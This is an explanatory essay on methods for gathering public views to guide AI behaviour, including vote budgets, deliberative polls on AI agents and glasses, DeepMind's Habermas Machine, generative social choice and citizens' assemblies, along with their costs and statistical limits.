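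Nearly everyone strongly favoured equal pay for women and men when answering on the scale. When respondents had a budget of votes, women cast more votes for equal pay than men did. Developers who consult the public about AI often get similar near-unanimous support for principles such as honesty, and a vote budget could show which principles people would give up last.

The budget also adds error. Someone who cares about eight issues has to reduce their votes on some of them, perhaps almost at random, while someone who cares about one has credits to spare. Cavaillé and colleagues report that the noise grew along with the signal. They also point out that two people who each cast three votes may not care equally. The budget shows how each person ranks their own concerns, but not whether one person cares more about everything than another.

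People seem to like having votes to distribute, as they do in cumulative voting. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), survey respondents tried both ranked and cumulative voting on a platform that cities use to let residents allocate public money. They rated cumulative voting 7.63 out of 10 for letting them express their preferences, compared with 6.06 for ranked voting, and 75% preferred cumulative voting. But they leaned towards a simpler, less accurate method when asked to choose between that and a complex, accurate one, with an average of 0.687 on a scale from 0 to 1.

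### One extra mark

A budget has to be divided among several issues, so it suits a survey about principles better than a button under a single reply. Developers who ask raters to compare replies can instead ask whether each preference is strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that many preference datasets already record this, and that people find it easier than putting a number on how much they value a reply. The paper treats a preference as strong when a rater values one reply more than the other by more than a fixed amount.

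This extra mark would help with the Pell Grant example, in which plain comparisons favour leaving the grant out by 80 to 20, although the minority has far more at stake. If *strong* means a difference of more than 5 points, the developer would also see 20 strong preferences for mentioning the grant and none for leaving it out.

The mark helps only if people use the threshold in roughly the same way, and graded words still have no fixed numerical value. *Hidden Distances* (2026) examines this problem on a major Danish voting advice website, which matches voters with candidates by their answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Changing the assumed distances between the answers changed which candidates the website recommended. The effects differed between parties, between moderate and more extreme candidates, and between men and women.

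| Method | Extra cost per rater | What it adds to a one-word rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak mark | One more tap per comparison | Rough intensity |
| Importance question | One more question per item | Rough intensity, with no need to choose between issues |
| Budget of votes | A 90-second video and more dropouts; 10% of data lost, compared with 4% for scales | How much a person cares about each issue relative to the others |
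| Scored criteria | Six ratings per prompt, or up to 120 for 20 prompts, plus optional writing | What the rater wanted from the reply |
| Interview and value card | A median of 15 minutes for the whole process and about 35,000 tokens of AI processing | The value behind an answer and, with a careful interviewer, its conditions |

The interviews and story ratings took 500 people about 125 hours in total, so a developer could run them with a sample of the public but not after every thumbs-down. Excluding the video, the budget took about as long to answer as the scale with importance questions.

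### Reasons that people make up afterwards

Asking for reasons assumes that people know why they judged as they did, and psychologists have found that they often don't. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair. When the researchers asked them why they had chosen it, no shopper mentioned its position.

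People can also give reasons for moral views they don't hold. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate moral statements on a questionnaire, then used a trick page to reverse the meaning of two of them. When participants reviewed their answers, about two-thirds accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for the opposite of their original position.

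Participants in CoVal could have done something similar, because they ranked the replies before they rated or wrote any criteria. A person who liked a reply for its length might have decided afterwards that they had wanted thoroughness. In the moral graph interview, the chatbot asks about real choices from a person's past. This makes it harder to repeat a slogan, but people also reconstruct their memories. The chatbot adds to the risk by offering interpretations. It told the woman who had changed her mind about abortion that she seemed to value maturing and reflecting, though she had not said so.

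Some evidence suggests that raters don't simply make up the reasons they give. CoVal's criteria predicted the choices of newcomers who had not written them, though only moderately well. In tests by Movva and colleagues, raters' written reasons matched measured features of the replies much more often than expected by chance.

A reason can also be useful to a developer even if it didn't cause the rating. A rater might dislike the tone of a one-sided reply but write that an assistant should present both sides. They may be wrong about what bothered them, but if they would still apply that standard to the next reply, including one whose tone they like, the developer can train on it.

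Developers can test whether raters hold the criteria they state. They could ask a random half of the raters for criteria before showing them any replies, and compare their answers with those of raters who see the replies first. They could also show each rater a reply that meets the rater's stated criterion but that the rater will probably dislike. For example, a person who asked for sources might see a well-sourced argument for the party they oppose. If they mark it *good*, they hold the standard they stated, and if they mark it *bad*, the developer can ask what the criterion left out.

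## Deliberation before the vote

Many participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey favoured letting assistants tailor political messages to individuals, but OpenAI refused to allow it because of the risk of large-scale targeting. Asking those participants for their reasons would have explained their view but would not have shown whether they would keep it after learning about the risk. A developer can find that out through deliberation, in which people receive information and exchange reasons before they judge.

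### Considered judgements

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to improve on ordinary polls, which often record preferences that people construct when asked and have barely thought about. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) quotes Fishkin's argument that people who deliberate learn facts, hear the arguments for and against a proposal, and come to considered judgements about those arguments.

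In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public first answers a questionnaire. Its members then read arguments for and against each proposal in a briefing that advisers with different views have checked for balance. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and each group writes questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other. At the end, everyone answers the same questionnaire again. The groups don't have to reach a joint verdict, and people give their final answers privately, which reduces the pressure to conform.

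People's opinions can change substantially when they deliberate. In September 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. According to Bzdek, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% once participants understood the cost. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 most partisan proposals.

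To find out whether a reply sounds friendly, a developer needs users' immediate reactions rather than considered judgements, and an expert panel would only hinder the measurement. Deliberation is more useful when a rule's effects are spread over many people or appear late, as with tailored persuasion or an assistant that reports its user's tax fraud.

Learning also makes participants less like the people they represent. If 60% of the public supports a rule but only 30% of the sample does after deliberating, both figures can be correct. Fishkin's approach treats the 30% figure as an estimate of what the public would think if everyone had the same chance to consider the question. But the public has not had that chance and may not accept a decision based on that estimate.

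### What the design can attribute to deliberation

People may also change their answers because of a news story, or because they have seen the questions before. Researchers therefore survey a control group of similar people who answer both questionnaires but don't deliberate. Suppose support for a rule rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 42% to 46% in the control group. The estimated effect of deliberation is

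(55 − 40) − (46 − 42) = 11 percentage points

This is correct if the participants would otherwise have changed by the same 4 points as the control group. Random assignment makes that likely. It is less certain if the participants are those who agreed to give up a weekend, since they may be unusually open to persuasion.

Even with an ideal control group, researchers can measure only the effect of the whole event. They can't tell whether people changed their minds because of the briefing, the experts or a forceful neighbour. They could separate these causes by adding other groups, such as one that only reads the briefing.

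Discussion also makes people's answers less independent, because members of a small group hear the same arguments and may follow the same confident speaker. To allow for this, researchers can divide the number of participants by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between the answers of people in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 319 participants provide about as much information as 168 independent ones. The margin of error on an even split rises from 5.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

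### Deliberative polls on AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run deliberative polls on generative AI with Meta since 2023. The first was about the principles that should guide chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 were in the control group. A 2024 poll in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

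Other companies joined in November 2025. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum on AI agents with 503 participants from India and the United States. The forum's partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but they were more open to these if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. An *agree* or *disagree* vote on whether agents should handle money would not have recorded that condition.

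The lab's newest published results come from another Meta forum in the same month, on AI glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on 319 Americans, who met by video on a platform that managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet people to talk and stepped in when someone was rude. They rated proposals from 0 to 10 before and after. These moved most among the proposals about present-day use:

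| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use AI glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% | +1.3 |
| There should be no rules for AI glasses at work or school | 26.8% | 17.4% | −1.1 |
| There should be no rules for AI glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | −1.0 |
| People should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in private | 70.3% | 83.5% | +0.8 |
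| Glasses should always process the surroundings and decide when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | −0.8 |
| Users should control when glasses process and record | 72.5% | 85.5% | +0.6 |

Of the 33 items with published averages, 16 changed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two.

Much of the change came from people who had given no opinion. Opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings rose by 18 percentage points, but support fell by 2. The share who answered "don't know" or gave no answer fell from 13.3% to 3.9%, and the share in the middle of the scale fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. On a proposal that glasses should ask permission before recording, missing answers fell by 10.5 points, but support and opposition both rose and the average hardly changed. Many people seem to have formed an opinion during deliberation, but not all in the same direction.

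It is harder to say how much of the change deliberation caused. The control group answered both questionnaires, but the lab's report compares the two groups only before the event. The changes in participants' answers therefore include the effects of anything else that happened between the two questionnaires.

Another concern is that Meta, which organised the event, sells AI glasses. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts, but 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. In all ten national samples since 2023, more people said after the event than before it that AI had a positive effect on their lives. The increase ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Participants may have learned about real benefits, or hours of discussing a company's plans may have made those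 plans seem more normal. The organisers could test this by giving half the groups a briefing written by critics of the company and comparing the final answers.

Participants learned more about terms than about how AI works. The share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51% to 79%. The share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. People can judge whether glasses should record strangers without this knowledge, but they would need it to judge a proposal about training data.

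Neither the lab nor the companies have named a product that changed because of these forums. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the findings and calls public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect. Kris Rose, then at Meta, told Democracy Technologies after the 2023 forum that the company was still working out how to use such input but that "the commitment is very real". OpenAI's survey gave people much less chance to think, but its effect on the Model Spec is easier to trace.

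### The Habermas Machine

Deliberative polls need experts, moderators and hours of everyone's time. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether language models could do part of this work by helping a group find common ground (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

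Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and reasons. A language model then drafted many possible group statements (for example, 32). A reward model trained on earlier participants' rankings used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election.

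Suppose five people discuss whether an assistant should report its user's tax fraud. Under draft A it never would, under draft B it would only after a warning, and under draft C it always would. The model predicts that two people would rank the drafts A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Draft B wins because it beats both A and C by three to two, although only one person would put it first. When no draft beats all the others, the system's voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the strongest chains of wins between drafts. The rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

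The participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote critiques of the winner. The system used the critiques to draft revised statements, which the group also ranked. Finally, everyone chose between the original winner and the revised winner. Each question took about 15 minutes.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as a mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but they still received stronger endorsement after the researchers corrected for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were ordinary participants, so the result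 doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. After writing critiques, these participants ranked revised statements from two versions of the system, one that was given the critiques and one that was not. They ranked the statements based on their critiques higher.

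The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index is the difference between the share of members who agree with a position and the share who disagree. A group of five split three to two scores 60 − 40 = 20 points. If one member of the minority changes sides, the score rises to 80 − 20 = 60. Agreement rose after people used the machine, but not when they exchanged opinions without a mediator. They found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative British sample.

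A group can also converge on a mistake. The machine replaced the mediator, but participants in these experiments received no briefing and questioned no experts, as they would in a deliberative poll. The machine also relies on a reward model, which, like other reward models, may score statements higher for their length or balanced tone.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add that the machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, but that its revised statements gave minority views extra weight. This may be because people who dislike a draft have more to write about it. Such weighting can be a reasonable aim, but here it was a side effect.

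*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several philosophical criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus, so a machine that searches for the most agreeable statement may work against what he valued. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already settles what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues partly accept this and present the voting rule as a visible setting that designers can adjust, for example to strengthen minority voices. But participants don't choose the rule, and a different rule could select a different statement from the same opinions.

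Others object that participants lose contact with each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation, whereas users of the Habermas Machine write to software and never speak to each other. *Habermolt* (2026) makes the practical criticism that people still have to read, write and come back for each round, even though AI can combine thousands of opinions quickly.

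One way to reduce that work is to let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) reports a test with 746 people. Most preferred to take part themselves, but they liked having an agent better than giving their views to a single AI model. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part directly. However, an agent had more influence when it was instructed to be wordier or less cooperative, so a person who knew this could gain an advantage over someone who simply described their views.

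### Several statements instead of one

A search for common ground produces one statement, which may suit nobody very well. Generative social choice uses a language model to write a short list of statements that represents each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Suppose 100 people discuss whether assistants should report crimes. Sixty want assistants never to report a user, 20 want a warning first, and 20 want every serious crime reported. In a list of five statements, each should stand for 20 people, so the largest group should get three and the others one each.

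Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, turn this idea into a guarantee called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the method matches each statement to n/k people, give or take one. The list satisfies the guarantee if nobody can find

- a group of at least n/k people and another statement
- that everyone in the group would rate at some level or higher,
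- while each of them rates their own matched statement below that level.

The method builds the list one statement at a time. It searches for a statement and a group of 20 people such that the lowest rating anyone in the group gives the statement is as high as possible. It adds the statement, sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that this satisfies the guarantee if the language model always predicts ratings correctly and finds the best statement.

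The guarantee protects only groups that are large enough and whose members agree. In the example, 19 people with a shared view are not guaranteed a statement. The people who remain for the last statement may have little in common without violating the guarantee.

A language model also can't read the opinions of a whole country at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if opinions have some structure, such as varying along a few dimensions, a random sample is enough with high probability, and its size doesn't have to grow with the population. Without any structure, the method could need an impractical number of queries even if the model read an eighth of the population at a time.

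In August 2024 the researchers tried the method on abortion. One hundred Americans answered questions in their own words, taking a median of 26 minutes, and GPT-4o produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

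This is a good result, but the method explains only part of it, because 78 people gave the same ratings when the researchers just asked GPT-4o for five statements. The more elaborate method did better on the researchers' test for overlooked groups. For each list, they looked for the largest group of people who would all rate one statement from the other list at or above some level, while each rated their own matched statement below that level. This group had five members for the new method and nine for the simple request. Both are well below the 20 that would break the guarantee, though the test considered only the ten statements in the two lists.

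*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as the only AI method so far with a provable guarantee of representation. But the proof assumes a perfect model, and in the trial GPT-4o's predictions were wrong by an average of 0.93 steps on a seven-step scale. A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a looser guarantee for imperfect models. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β steps and new statements can fall up to δ steps short of the best possible, a group can end up as much as 2β + δ steps below what the exact guarantee promises, or three steps if β and δ are both one.

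People in the abortion trial wrote alone, so the method summarises opinions without improving them. A developer could use it after a deliberative poll to record the views people still hold. The resulting list of five statements would show how opinion is divided on reporting crimes, but a single assistant still couldn't follow all of them.

### Accepting a result one dislikes

Deliberation can't settle a moral disagreement if the losing side rejects the process. About 1,000 American online workers took a survey on seven ways of setting social policy, including democratic representation, a debate between well-intentioned experts and thinking about an issue for a very long time. On average they approved of all seven, and democratic representation was the most popular.

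The survey then asked people to imagine a future society whose members were much wiser and better informed, and where the method had led to a conclusion opposite to their own. Approval fell but stayed positive. Even when the unwelcome result concerned abortion, people still leaned towards accepting six of the seven methods. The exception was a policy that their friends and family agreed with.

This gives some support to training AI on the results of a fair process rather than on people's current moral views. But every question asked whether people agreed with a statement, which can bias them toward agreeing, and the sample was not representative. Most people also expected each method to move society closer to their own view. Any defeat they accepted was hypothetical, which is easy to do, and the survey didn't ask about AI.

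### Proposals for citizens' bodies

A citizens' assembly works much like a deliberative poll but asks its members to agree on recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes one in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The work took over 1,000 hours in total, or more than 25 per member. With 40 people, the margin of error on an even split is about 15 percentage points, so the assembly's votes are a poor measure of how many residents would agree, and the assembly is more useful for its recommendations and the reasons behind them.

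Campaigners want to extend deliberation to international decisions. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* calls for community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly representing humanity's diversity, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Its independence would address the worry about organisers who have an interest in the result. But those companies and governments would still have to carry out the decision, and they could ignore a body they had no part in creating.

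Frazier's proposed citizens' council would have a clearer source of power, because some federal contracts would depend on its choice of constitutions. Experts from government and industry would compile the members' briefing material, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably help vet it. The centre would also test models trained on each constitution, so members would see evidence of what their choices do, which participants in Collective Constitutional AI never had. It could reconvene the council if advances in AI made a constitution inadequate. But industry would help write the briefing on constitutions that industry had submitted. Publishing the material and giving critics a fixed share of it would reduce this conflict of interest.

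Rose suggests that the public set values and priorities and that experts work out how to apply them. This fits what people can learn in a few weekends. It also leaves experts a good deal of discretion.

### Joining a small group to a mass vote

A small group can study a question properly before a mass vote shows whether the wider public agrees. On abortion in Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected members recommended changing the constitutional ban in 2017, and voters approved its removal by 66% to 34% in 2018. The assembly's members had learned far more about the issue than most voters, but the voters made the final decision.

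The British think tank Demos is trying a version with more exchange between the two groups. Its *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial in the London borough of Camden, where more than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they needed social care. Forty-one of them, selected at random to reflect the local population, discussed those priorities in three online sessions. Other residents then respond to the group's ideas, and the group meets again to reach its conclusions. The broad rounds limit the organisers' control over the agenda and expose ideas that only make sense to people who attended the sessions. But the 41 came from residents who had already chosen to respond, so the random selection doesn't remove the first round's self-selection. The trial is also expensive, with a budget of €1 million across Camden and a second council.

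An AI developer could use quick ratings in the broad rounds to find rules that divide people or on which they often press *pass*. A deliberating group would then examine those rules and write a proposal with its reasons. Finally, the developer would ask a large random sample to vote, showing half of them the proposal with its reasons and the rest only the proposal.

Suppose 80% of the deliberating group supports a ban on tailored political persuasion. Support is 45% in the half of the voters who see only the proposal and 65% in the half who also read the group's reasons. A page of reasons has then raised support by 20 points at very little cost per voter. The remaining 15 points could come from the discussion, the experts, pressure within the group or its small size. If support had been 45% in both halves, the developer would know that the group's reasons don't persuade people who weren't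 there, and that adopting the ban would mean overruling the public's current view.
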